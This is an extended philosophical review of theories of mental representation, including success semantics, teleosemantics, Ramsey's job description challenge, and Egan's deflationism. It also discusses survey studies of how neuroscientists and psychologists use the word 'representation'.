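In *Success semantics*, Nanay tries to save the idea by applying it only to the states that immediately precede action. Correctness then only has to make success more likely, not guarantee it. According to Foxall and Pinheiro, the proposal is that a condition *C* is the correctness condition of a pragmatic representation *R* if *C* raises the probability that the action immediately following *R* will succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. A further clause picks out the right action. Being right about where a pen is makes it easier to pick up, whatever else one thinks, but it helps with writing only if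 one also has the right idea of how to write. The content of *R* therefore concerns picking up the pen rather than writing with it.

Suppose a person reaches for a mug that looks empty but is full of lead shot. The mug weighs 900 grams, compared with 300 when empty, so lifting it takes a force of about 8.8 newtons rather than 2.9. The person's hand arrives in the right place and the fingers open to the right width, but the arm pulls upwards with only 3.5 newtons, so the mug stays on the table.

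We can find the content of *R* by keeping the state fixed and varying the mug. The same pull would lift a 300-gram mug smoothly but jerk a 50-gram one into the air. The lift is most likely to succeed if the mug weighs about 300 grams, so *R* represents it as weighing about that much. *R* represents the mug's location and size correctly but its weight incorrectly.

The lift's failure does not make *R* wrong. If a friend had pushed the mug up from below, the lift would have succeeded and *R* would still have been wrong. If the mug had weighed 300 grams and slipped because the handle was wet, the lift would have failed even though *R* was correct. Success semantics can therefore distinguish a false state from an unsuccessful action, which a defender of representations must do to answer the enactivist claim that only the action fails.

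However, the separation is not yet secure. González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that Nanay's version still cannot deal with the countless unforeseen obstacles to an action. If someone has glued the mug to the table, the lift will fail even if *R* is right about the weight. The absence of glue therefore makes success more likely, so the definition seems to make it part of *R*'s content, along with the absence of earthquakes.

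A defender could answer that the state behind the lift can take different values, each suited to a different weight. One value suits 300 grams and another suits 900, but none is suited to glue in this way. This seems right, but it adds something to the theory. The content excludes glue because the state's possible values match the mug's possible weights, and that match is a kind of correspondence.

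In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection: theories of this type tie content too closely to success to explain it. If being correct just means making success likely, saying that a lift succeeded because *R* was correct tells us little. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends success-linked theories against this charge. In the mug example, at least, the explanation is informative, because *R* being correct about weight just means that the mug weighs about 300 grams, which anyone could check with kitchen scales before the lift.

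### Finding the content without language

Foxall and Pinheiro doubt that psychologists could discover the content of a pragmatic representation. They think only the person who has a perceptual experience has direct access to it, and scientists learn about it by asking what the person believes. Foxall and Pinheiro would compare the content people state with the content their successful actions reveal. But Nanay thinks pragmatic representations are mostly unconscious, so people cannot report them. Nanay told Foxall and Pinheiro that the evidence comes from "fine grained motor behavior and not verbal behavior". They object that psychologists would then be inferring the cause from the behaviour it is meant to explain. A psychologist would see someone pull weakly on the mug, conclude that the person represented it as light, and then cite that representation to explain the weak pull.

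That would be circular if the psychologist had observed only one lift. But with many lifts, the psychologist could use some to estimate the weight a person expects and predict others. Someone whose first pull suits 300 grams should lift a 300-gram mug smoothly and jerk a lighter one upwards. If the psychologist changes how the mug looks without changing its weight, the initial pull should change too. These predictions could be false, so they test the estimate.

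Requiring verbal reports would also make it impossible to discover what animals and infants represent, and Nanay's proposal is largely about the abilities that adults share with them. Foxall and Pinheiro themselves note that people are often bad at reporting their own states. Still, an enactivist could accept every prediction, deny that the state has content, and say only that the arm was ready for a light mug. Experiments on movement can help establish which content a state has, if it has any.

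### A principle behind the representation

Omoge, in *On the immediate mental antecedent of action*, accepts that pragmatic representations exist but argues that something else comes before them. People with optic ataxia have difficulty reaching for things they can see, because one of the brain's visual pathways is damaged. Nanay would presumably say that these people's pragmatic representations are incorrect, and Omoge asks why they are incorrect.

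Omoge answers that the visual system relies on a built-in principle that objects in the space immediately around the body are reachable and graspable. Infants acquire this principle as their reaching improves, between about 15 and 36 weeks. The visual system then uses it as a premise in computing pragmatic representations, much as it assumes that light comes from above. Omoge thinks that optic ataxia blocks the principle, and cites a patient, IG, who overestimated how far she could reach by nearly 10 centimetres when looking at a distant point. Omoge concludes that the principle is the real immediate antecedent of action, because it develops first and helps to cause pragmatic representations.

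This conclusion depends on an unusual reading of "immediate". Omoge uses the word for the first state in the sequence that leads to an action, whereas Nanay is looking for the representation that directly guides the movement. Showing that a state comes earlier doesn't show that it comes immediately before the movement. The principle is also the same for every mug within reach, so it cannot by itself determine whether the arm pulls with 3 newtons or 9.

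The evidence also does not show that IG had lost the principle. She would have made the same kind of error if she still applied it but misjudged where reachable space ended. Omoge concedes that IG may have used the principle but applied it wrongly, and thinks the argument works either way. Even so, Omoge is right that a complete explanation of a bad reach must include how the incorrect representation arose.

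### Whether such minimal states are representations at all

Gallagher argues that the states in these theories have lost so many of the usual features of representations that they should not be called representations. One of those features is decoupling, the ability to stand in for something absent. Gallagher doubts that the states controlling a movement can be decoupled, because they depend from moment to moment on input from the eyes, muscles and joints. Clark and his colleague Rick Grush proposed that the brain contains a model that predicts the body's next position. They admitted that its states are "not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input".

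The philosopher Mark Rowlands replied that a state is decoupled enough to count as a representation if it can misrepresent. Suppose a cricketer misses a ball in plain sight because their fingers point up when they should point down. The fingers did not track the ball properly. Gallagher answers that decoupling normally means being detached from the object, as when someone in an armchair imagines a catch with no actual ball present, and that this person gets nothing wrong. Gallagher thinks the failed catch is a failure of the dynamic relation between the player and the ball, and that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation.

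Some of Gallagher's criticisms apply to Rowlands more than to Nanay. Gallagher objects that the movements Rowlands wrote about, such as the positioning of the fingers, are not internal, but Nanay's pragmatic representations are. Nanay also gives an example closer to real decoupling. If you put a book down and close your eyes, you can still pick it up. No light from the book is guiding your hand, so Nanay attributes the success to mental imagery that represents the book's location. He treats such imagery as a variant of pragmatic representation. If the same sort of state guides the hand with the eyes open and closed, then it can do so without current visual input.

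The heavy mug supports the same reply. Its weight has no effect on the hand until the person starts to lift, so the initial pull has to depend on something in the person that anticipates the weight. Gallagher accepts that motor control involves anticipation, but sees it as part of a continuous process that perception keeps updating. He may be right, but the process can still be set for the wrong weight.

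Gallagher's harder challenge is about who uses the information. When a person shapes their hand to fit a mug, an observer can learn something about the mug from the hand. Gallagher denies that the hand's shape is therefore information for the person's own motor system. Showing that a state correlates with the mug and that the action goes wrong without that state does not fully answer him, because a purely mechanical link could have both features.

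### Guidance and correspondence

In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski develops this point into an argument against any theory on which guiding action is enough to make a state a representation. One target is the psychologist Mark Bickhard's theory that an organism's most basic representations indicate that some action is possible. Each has as its content the conditions under which that action would succeed. Another target is Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg's view that a state represents whatever the organism normally uses it to guide its actions towards.

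Gładziejewski objects that one could describe the same facts as these theories do without mentioning representations. An internal state leads to an action, which succeeds in some conditions and not in others. Calling those conditions the state's content, he argues, explains nothing further. The philosopher William Ramsey compared many supposed representations to the firing pin of a gun, which responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the round but doesn't represent the trigger. Gładziejewski thinks the cells that make a frog snap at a passing fly are much the same. He also cites Randall Beer's simulated agent, which catches circles and avoids diamonds. Its internal activity appears to meet Bickhard's conditions for representation, although Beer found nothing in its network that worked as a representation of either shape.

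Bickhard could reply that an organism can notice when its action has failed, and so discover that its representation was wrong. Gładziejewski answers that this assumes what is at issue, because a failed action reveals an incorrect representation only if a representation was guiding the action.

To show what is missing, Gładziejewski imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local resident, one follows a trail of red balls, and one uses a map. Only the map user directly uses a representation, and succeeds because the map's layout resembles that of the streets. Gładziejewski therefore proposes a two-factor theory, on which a representation must guide action and its success must depend on a structural similarity to what it represents. One can test for this dependence by changing the similarity. If someone redraws the map so that it no longer matches the streets, its user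 should get lost.

The test needs some care, because moving the red balls would also send their follower the wrong way. The map differs from the balls because it stands in for streets that its user has not yet reached, while the balls lie along the route itself.

Nanay's account can meet the two-factor requirement, at least in a modest form. The possible values of the state that sets the lifting force run from low to high, as the possible weights of mugs do, and a lift tends to succeed when the value matches the weight. The same correspondence excluded glue from the content of *R*. But it consists only in an ordering along a single scale. Gładziejewski holds that covariation alone is not enough, and it isn't obvious that an ordering of forces has enough structure to count as more than covariation.

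The frog may be a less clear counterexample than Gładziejewski supposes. If an experimenter removes the area on one side of a frog's brain where the visual nerve ends, the nerve eventually grows into the remaining side, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski treats this as a rearranged chain of causes, like the wiring of a light switch. But the errors are systematic, as we would expect if different places in that part of the brain corresponded to different places in front of the frog and the new connections had reversed the correspondence. By Gładziejewski's own standard, the frog might therefore represent where to snap, even if nothing in its brain represents the target as a fly.

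## What a state must do to count as a representation

Gładziejewski's complaint about the frog, that calling a trigger a representation explains nothing, is a version of what William Ramsey calls the job description challenge in "Demands on a representational theory", the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Anyone who says that an internal state is a representation should be able to explain, in physical or computational terms, what it does as a representation.

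A scientist who calls a state a representation must describe more than a link in a chain of causes, because a relay is also such a link. Similarly, a biologist who calls a structure a pump must show that it moves material from one place to another. Saying that it absorbs a chemical is not enough, because a sponge also absorbs.

The challenge is separate from the problem of what gives a state its particular content. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because its position depends on where magnetic north is. But it works as a representation because people read it to find their way, and someone could understand the needle's physics without knowing that. Nobody reads the states inside a brain, so a theorist has to find a mechanical process that does the reader's job, without giving that process a mind.

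Ramsey thinks many supposed representations fail the test because they are only detectors, which he calls receptors. Scientists often say that a state represents something because that thing reliably activates it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, yet nobody thinks its job is to represent them. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, adds the Venus flytrap, whose prey-detecting mechanism would count as representing on the same grounds as edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex. If all detectors represent, the theory that minds work by representing becomes what Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis".

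Ramsey compares talk of representation in research on neural networks and the brain to astronomy after Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres held the stars in position as they circled the Earth. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed to be held in position, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey argues that representations helped explain the mind in older theories, which treated it as a manipulator of symbols, and that researchers on neural networks and the brain have mostly kept the word without that explanatory role. As Sprevak summarises the argument, these researchers could talk of relays instead and carry on much as before.

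Ward says that Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation* (2018), denies that a scientific term has to match the everyday notion of representation. That is reasonable, since scientists often give ordinary words new meanings. But anyone who drops the everyday notion can no longer assume that a "representation" can be mistaken, and has to show separately that it can.

### What the toad's state means

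Teleological theories hold that a state's content depends on what natural selection or learning set it up to do. Scientific practice gives these theories some support. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Karen Neander's work describes how researchers use the effects of brain damage to learn how normal vision works. Their reasoning assumes that parts of the visual system have functions they can fail to perform, and that visual states can be in error.

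But a state's function may not settle what the state is about. Suppose a state in a toad's visual system makes the toad snap at prey, and each event below activates that state. Whether the state represents an event correctly depends on which content we give it.

| What activates the state | "Worm-like motion" | "Food" | "Small moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm crawls past | Right | Right | Right |
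| An experimenter moves a cardboard strip like a worm | Right | Wrong | Right |
| An edible beetle runs past, not moving like a worm | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A pebble rolls past | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Nothing is there, but an experimenter stimulates the nerve | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The state helped ancestral toads survive because it led them to food. It did so by responding to a certain kind of motion, and the things that moved that way were small. The evolutionary history is therefore consistent with the state representing food, that kind of motion, or small things. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Neander takes the toad to represent moving, worm-like stimuli, while the philosopher Nicholas Shea takes it to represent nutritious flying objects.

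Another objection to teleological theories, from Ramsey, is that a state can have a function without having the function of representing. On one reading of Millikan, a state is a representation if some other process "consumes" it by treating it as a sign of some condition. Ramsey thinks it is clear enough what this means for animals that respond to calls, but not for processes inside a brain. He thinks Fred Dretske's theory has the opposite fault, because it describes the state's job in purely mechanical terms that leave out anything recognisable as representing.

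### Correlations that explain success

Shea's 2018 account adds several conditions to correlation. Replying to critics in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea explains the account with the example of a rat in a maze. The rat is at location L when it learns where some food is, and it sets off in the right direction. Rats behave like this because similar journeys led to food in the past. Shea says natural selection or learning has "stabilised" the behaviour, along with the internal computations that produce it.

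A cell R in a rat's brain fires while the rat is at a location L. R carries information about a condition C if C is more likely when R fires than in general, or P(C|R) > P(C). If the rat spends 5 per cent of its time at L but is there on 80 per cent of the occasions when R fires, then R carries information about being at L. R might carry just as much information about a black dot on the floor at L. But setting off in a particular direction gets the rat food because the rat is at L, and the dot matters only as a sign that it is there. Shea concludes that R represents L and not the dot.

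Many states affect behaviour only through other states. Suppose some states in an animal's visual system correlate with colour and others with small movements in the image, and the brain combines them into a state that correlates with an object's direction of motion. The animal then reaches for the object. The direction explains why the reach succeeds, while colour only helps explain how the later state comes to correlate with direction. The contents of the earlier states therefore have to fit the computation as a whole, which rules out many accidental correlations.

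When Shea applies the account to the frog, he concludes that its state means "fly" rather than "little black thing", because an object doesn't nourish a frog by being black. By the same reasoning, the toad's state means "food", so it misrepresents the cardboard strip. Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains, for instance between "fly" and "nutritious flying object". He also notes that early visual signals usually serve several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

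Egan objected that many causal relations connect an animal to its surroundings, and that choosing this one to determine content reflects the theorist's interests. Shea replied that whether flies or blackness cause frogs to survive doesn't depend on anyone's interests. He is right, but this doesn't yet explain why the causes of survival, rather than the causes of the state's activation, should determine content. He also argued that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces some outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. If content is supposed to explain success and failure, this is a good reason to tie it to what made the behaviour useful.

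### Maps and detectors

Ramsey thinks that structural representations can meet the job description challenge. Morgan (2013) explains in *Representations gone mental* that, according to their supporters, these structures represent by working as internal models of other systems. One of Ramsey's examples, which Egan discusses, is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a groove with the same curve guides its wheels. Ramsey counts this as representation because the system uses a structure that matches the tunnel. But the philosopher François Tonneau objected that a key would then represent a lock.

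Another worry is that structural representations and detectors differ only in degree. Ward lists Morgan among several philosophers who think Ramsey dismissed detectors too quickly, and a simple argument supports them. A cell that fires faster as prey comes closer has a range of firing rates that mirrors a range of distances. Even an on-off detector has two states that correspond to prey being present and absent. Adding more levels and dimensions eventually produces something like a map, but there is no obvious point at which a relay becomes a representation.

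For Shea, a state is a structural representation only if later computations use the relations between its parts. A rat planning a route uses the relations between its representations of places because these relations match those between the places. Following the psychologist Randy Gallistel, Shea says that computations don't use the relations between representations of different colours in this way. Structural representations differ in kind from other representations, but this doesn't restore Ramsey's contrast, because on Shea's account states without such structure can also represent.

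### States that direct action

Ward argues that these theories were designed for descriptive states and don't explain when a directive state is a representation. Ward calls the directive counterpart of a detector a "trigger". For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but we need not say that it represents the command to contract.

Ward proposes that a directive state represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, may lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position. Treating the state as representing grasping explains how it can produce the same result through different movements. Ward also requires that small changes in the state make small differences to the outcome.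 This second condition excludes states in the cerebellum that keep the body balanced during a throw, since they contribute to almost any action.

Under Ward's test, if the toad's state always produced the same movement, it would not count as a command, regardless of what it described. But a very simple signal could pass the test, because neurons in later circuits might adapt the movement to the object. The test may therefore reveal more about how the rest of the system uses a state than about the state itself.

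### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks no test of this kind is needed, because content about the world isn't part of a scientific explanation. She developed the view over many years and defends it at length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. Part of the visual system smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates how the intensity changes across it. A simplified version of the calculation adds the intensities on either side of each point and subtracts twice the point's own intensity. If the intensities in a row are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the results for the middle four points are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks where the intensity jumps.

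Egan calls these numbers the mathematical content of the states. As with the adding machine, assigning numbers to the states is a way of describing how they cause one another, so she sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent numbers. The theory also has what she calls an ecological component, which describes the animal's normal environment, including reliable correlations between internal states and distant objects. Here it would include the fact that sharp jumps in light usually occur at the edges of things. Egan argues that these facts, together with the computation and the structures that carry it out, explain how the animal can see where objects end. They form the "theory proper", and "this state represents an edge" is a gloss on it.

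The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability in question and lets scientists call some runs of the process accurate and others mistaken. It can also serve as a placeholder before anyone knows the details of the mechanism. But a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. As with the frog, Egan lets scientists with different interests describe the toad's state as "nutritious flying object" or "worm-like motion". The cardboard strip fools the toad on the first description but not on the second, and Egan holds that there is no further fact about which description is correct.

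Egan therefore rejects part of Ramsey's challenge. Ramsey wants a theory to explain representation without reducing it to a chain of mere relays, but Egan replies that successful reductions often seem to make their subject disappear. Biochemistry, for example, explained life without finding a life force. In her view, a theory posits representations if it identifies states that play a causal role and a gloss assigns them content. These states can include patterns of activity in the middle layers of an artificial network, which Ramsey would call relays. The drawback is that whether a network contains representations depends partly on whether someone has a use for describing it that way.

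### Can content be indeterminate and still real?

Orlandi objects that Egan's argument from indeterminacy doesn't show that the toad's neurons represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests, even if we can't say exactly what they represent. Some descriptions of that content are clearly wrong, given how the mechanism works and where toads live. It also doesn't matter that the same kind of state might have represented something else in another system. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on how people use it, but it still measures something in each case.

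The last row of the table supports Orlandi. When an experimenter stimulates the nerve with nothing in front of the toad, all three candidate contents are false, so the state is wrong whichever content we choose. Misrepresentation therefore does not always require a precise content. In a passage of the book quoted in Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan accepts that the causal processes direct an animal's activity at parts of the world, but she denies that this directedness yields "determinate content and correctness conditions" without a gloss. Orlandi's argument suggests that directedness alone may yield rough correctness conditions, which would be enough for a modest realism.

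### Content in a study of faces

By Egan's standards, content belongs to the theory proper only if it helps distinguish one kind of state from another and something other than the theorist's convenience determines it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts these standards and argues that content sometimes meets them.

Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of macaques by the neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell in the relevant areas seemed to multiply these numbers by a set of weights and add the results. Suppose each face had only four numbers, two for shape and two for appearance, and one face scored (2, 1, 3, 0). A cell with weights (1, 2, 0, 0) would give 4, and a cell with weights (0, 0, 1, 2) would give 3. If a change in skin texture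 raised the third score to 5, only the second cell's output would change.

Both cells compute a dot product. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content, since one represents shape and the other appearance. Egan could reply that the cells compute different functions because their weights differ, and that their relation to shape or appearance belongs to the ecological component. Heemskerk answers that the weights explain nothing about recognising faces unless we know which features they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes correlations with features of the world, so the example alone doesn't refute her.

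Heemskerk has a better argument about what the brain itself can decode. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but send its signals only to neurons that treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk argues that the content of a state can include only differences that earlier stages can detect and later stages can use. These limits don't depend on scientists' interests. Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that whether the brain reads the cells in the same way needs further testing. He also concedes that "face" is only a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao gave it no technical definition.

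This principle gives a different answer from Shea's about the toad. If the toad's brain responds identically to worms and worm-like cardboard, its state cannot distinguish the two, which favours "worm-like motion" as the content. Shea's account favours "food", because food made the behaviour useful. Both principles rely on objective facts, but a realist still needs a reason to prefer one of them. Egan can say that they answer different questions about the toad, as she would expect.

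### Are the vehicles any more secure?

Other critics attack Egan's claim that the vehicles are real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that nobody can tell which activity is the vehicle just by looking at a brain. Experimenters search for signals that correlate with something, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treat those signals as representing it. They may then revise both the content and the vehicle, for example by deciding that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important to this process to leave out of the theory. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either realism about both content and vehicles or pragmatism about both.

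In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts their description of the research but denies that the features experimenters look for are contents. She calls these features "objective determinants of content" and says that their relation to the vehicle is part of the theory. A provisional content may help scientists discover a vehicle without being essential to it. She adds that scientists want theories that still apply in environments where the original gloss would not. This is a good answer to an argument about how scientists find vehicles, but it doesn't settle whether the finished theory can do without content.

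Shagrir's *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* raises that problem with an electronic gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one input is high. If high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0, the gate computes OR. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Suppose the gate controls a robot arm with touch sensors on its left and right sides. OR explains the arm's movement if high voltages signal pressure, but AND explains it if low voltages do. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. Content would then be part of the computation that Egan wants to describe without it.

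Egan might say that the gate's causal connections to the sensors and the arm determine its mathematical content. Shagrir notes that other philosophers have appealed to causal or environmental facts like these, and Egan's ecological component seems able to include them. But the example still shows that the physical process inside a device doesn't always determine its mathematical content.

### Why Egan is not a radical enactivist

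Egan and the radical enactivists agree that content does not explain how perception and action work. Egan says Hutto and Myin's "hard problem of content" leaves three options: give up content, hope for a better natural explanation of it, or treat it as a basic feature of the world. Hutto and Myin take the first. Egan adds a fourth option, to keep content but confine it to the gloss. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* responds on behalf of radical enactivism that deflationism removes a crucial motivation for positing mental representations. It argues that if deflationists are right, then some cognition has no content, as radical enactivists say.

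Egan and radical enactivists differ less over content than over what happens inside the brain. Egan's explanations rely on internal states that carry out particular computations, such as subtracting the hand's position from the mug's. Evidence that the brain performs no such computation would refute that explanation of reaching. Radical enactivists' explanations rely mainly on the interaction between an organism and its surroundings, and do not need such computations.

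Hutto and Myin think that some language-dependent thought really has content, but Egan treats even the content of ordinary beliefs as a gloss. Chirimuuta objects that scientific explanations leave out meaning because they deal only with causes, so the omission is no evidence against meaning. In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan answers that we do not have to choose between scientific and everyday views of the mind. When we attribute beliefs to people, we identify causes of their behaviour, but we also hold them to standards of rationality, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

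## Surveys of what scientists mean by representation

Ramsey and Egan make claims about how scientists use the word "representation". Philosophers usually support such claims with a few chosen studies, but some researchers have asked scientists directly.

### Asking for a definition

*Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017) reports a survey of authors from two fields. Place-cell researchers record neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers in multivariate pattern analysis train statistical classifiers to infer what a person is perceiving from a brain scan. In 2016, Vilarroya emailed 266 of these authors to ask how they would intuitively define representation, whether it can be measured, and in what unit, such as a cell or a network. Vilarroya received 102 replies.

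There were nearly as many definitions as replies, but all but one of the respondents mentioned both something neural and something it is related to, usually in the environment. Some wrote that the neural activity points to a feature of the world, others that it carries information about the feature, encodes it, or maps or mirrors it. Vilarroya thinks most of them could accept a minimal definition of a neural representation as a pattern of activity that stands for some feature of the environment.

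That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Vilarroya selected papers that already used "representation" to mean standing for something. It also leaves much unspecified, including what "information" means. Place-cell researchers usually mean a statistical dependence between firing and stimulus, while researchers who use pattern analysis usually mean the thing the activity is about. Almost all the authors accepted representations at any scale, from single cells to the whole brain.

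Vilarroya also drew up criteria from the replies and the wider literature. One criterion is that a pattern must be able to play its representational role even when the thing it represents is absent. This is close to the decoupling that Gallagher could not find in the states that control movement.

### Asking researchers to apply the word

Because people can often use a word well without being able to define it, Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, presented researchers with fictional experiments and asked how they would describe the results. In one experiment, people looked at alternating pictures of faces and houses while a microelectrode recorded from single neurons in the fusiform face area, a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. Respondents saw the recording and rated six descriptions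 of it from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three were what philosophers call intentional (the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it), two were causal (the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it), and the sixth was that the activity carries information about the stimulus.

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it, so the response rate to the emails was at most about 5 per cent. After exclusions, Favela and Machery list 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

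A very large majority in each field answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?" But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular brain response represented the stimulus, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to agree that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. The answers about representation clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. In this scenario, the description being rated accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the respondent's discipline accounted for only 0.3 per cent.

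Favela and Machery also varied the scenarios to find out what would make people more willing to use the word:

| What Favela and Machery varied | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
| The response came from one neuron or from a whole brain area | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
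| The area merely correlated with faces, or also belonged to a network for recognising them | None found |

In a final scenario, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresentation" as a description of this response, while philosophers were more willing to call it an error. Before collecting the data, Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and would accept talk of misrepresentation, but both predictions were wrong.

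*Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024) concludes that the concept is unclear and confused, in special senses of both words. It is unclear in that researchers have few commitments about what a representation must be like. It is confused in that they use one word both for representations, which can be wrong, and for natural signs such as tree rings, which cannot.

### How much the answers show

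Someone with a clear concept of representation might still have chosen the middle of the scale. On Shea's account, for example, they would need to know whether the correlation with faces helps to explain why some behaviour succeeds, and a recording of activity does not reveal that. The network scenario partly answers this objection, because it gave the area a role in a larger system and the ratings for "represents" did not change. But it tested only what the area contributes to that system, which is not the kind of function that teleological theories rely on.

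The evidence of confusion is weaker. A reader of the precis suggested that scientists may want to know much more about a brain area before they call its response a mistake, and Favela and Machery conceded that their data could not rule this out. Respondents were reluctant to call the response a misrepresentation, but they were also reluctant to describe it as an error in other terms. That would make sense if they thought a single odd response might be noise.

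Another criticism is that the survey asked the wrong question. In a 2023 commentary published under the survey's own title, Richmond argues that the conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops a similar objection with the example of researchers who study disinformation as if it were a virus, which lets them use models of how infections spread. They would probably hesitate or say no if asked whether a false news story *is* a virus, but that would not make the concept useless to them. "Representation" might likewise help neuroscientists choose models, frame questions or communicate with other laboratories, even if they cannot say which brain states are representations. To find out, researchers would have to give scientists a research task, change the concepts they use for it, and see whether they do better or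 worse.

This is a good objection to eliminating the word because of the survey, but it is a weaker defense of the philosophical arguments that use the word. Someone who infers from neuroscience that brains contain states with accuracy conditions needs "representation" to refer to such states.

Even a perfect survey of usage could not settle whether brains represent. In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists would have agreed that burning releases phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Conversely, biologists use "gene" in several ways, and nobody doubts heredity for that reason. The near-unanimous agreement that cognition involves representations is also hard to interpret. Inman Harvey, a longtime critic of the concept, wrote in a commentary on the precis that one respondent may mean that representations explain cognition, and another that they are among the things a theory of cognition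 should explain. Harvey also noted that the sample had no clear group of artificial intelligence researchers, so it provides little evidence of how they use the word.

### Eliminating, restricting or tolerating the word

In the original survey article, Favela and Machery considered reforming the concept or eliminating it, and did not choose between them. In the precis they judged both unlikely to succeed, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and won't give up a word they use constantly unless someone offers a replacement that works as well. They added a third option, accepting the imprecision and asking what it is good for. A loose concept of the gene lets molecular biologists talk to biologists who study behaviour, and a loose concept of representation might do the same for the sciences of the mind. They developed this option in a later article, which drew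 replies from Egan, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist John Krakauer.

*What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) brought all five together for a podcast. Favela's own preference was to eliminate the concept. Machery had lost faith in reform, because the meanings of words drift and scientists soon ignore or alter a proposed definition. Cao gave temperature as an example of a concept that scientists had reformed from within, though Machery pointed out that this took hundreds of years.

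Krakauer wants to restrict the word "representation". In *Where did real representations go*, he calls tolerated imprecision "a sad fate" for such an important concept. On the podcast, he argued that people plainly have mental representations, since diseases such as Alzheimer's take them away. But neuroscientists also use the word for mere correlations between neurons and stimuli, and he argued that using one word for both makes the correlations seem to explain the mental capacity. He said that physiologists rarely write that the sensors in a muscle "represent" its position, but that researchers call the same sort of correlation a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex. Machery thought this was a plausible prediction that could be tested by analysing published papers.

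Cao agreed with most of this but saw no need to forbid the looser use, as long as nobody conflates the two senses. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa are even less concerned and regard the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress.

Egan denied that neuroscientists are confused. She thinks they have causal or statistical relations in mind and add representational talk as a gloss. Machery replied that the survey counts against this, because respondents who meant only a causal relation by "represents" should have rated it much like "responds to", and they did not. Krakauer doubted that the ratings reflect ordinary practice. A scientist rating six descriptions may notice a distinction they don't use in their everyday work. If he is right, the survey shows that researchers can tell the two kinds of description apart, but not that they do so when they write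 papers. Machery's proposed study of published texts would better test whether they do.

### Four questions to ask of an internal state

One can also ask which properties researchers have in mind instead of looking for a single meaning. In April 2026, Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, published a framework that separates four properties of an internal state: the state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system could use, and the system may actually use it.

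Baker and colleagues group conceptions of representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts as a representation. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the state must affect later processing or behaviour. They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research.

Their example of useful information in an unusable format is the retina's encoding of an object's identity. When someone looks at a mug, the signals leaving the eye must contain enough information to identify it, since the rest of the brain gets no other visual information. But whether a given retinal cell fires depends on the lighting, the angle and the background as much as on the mug.

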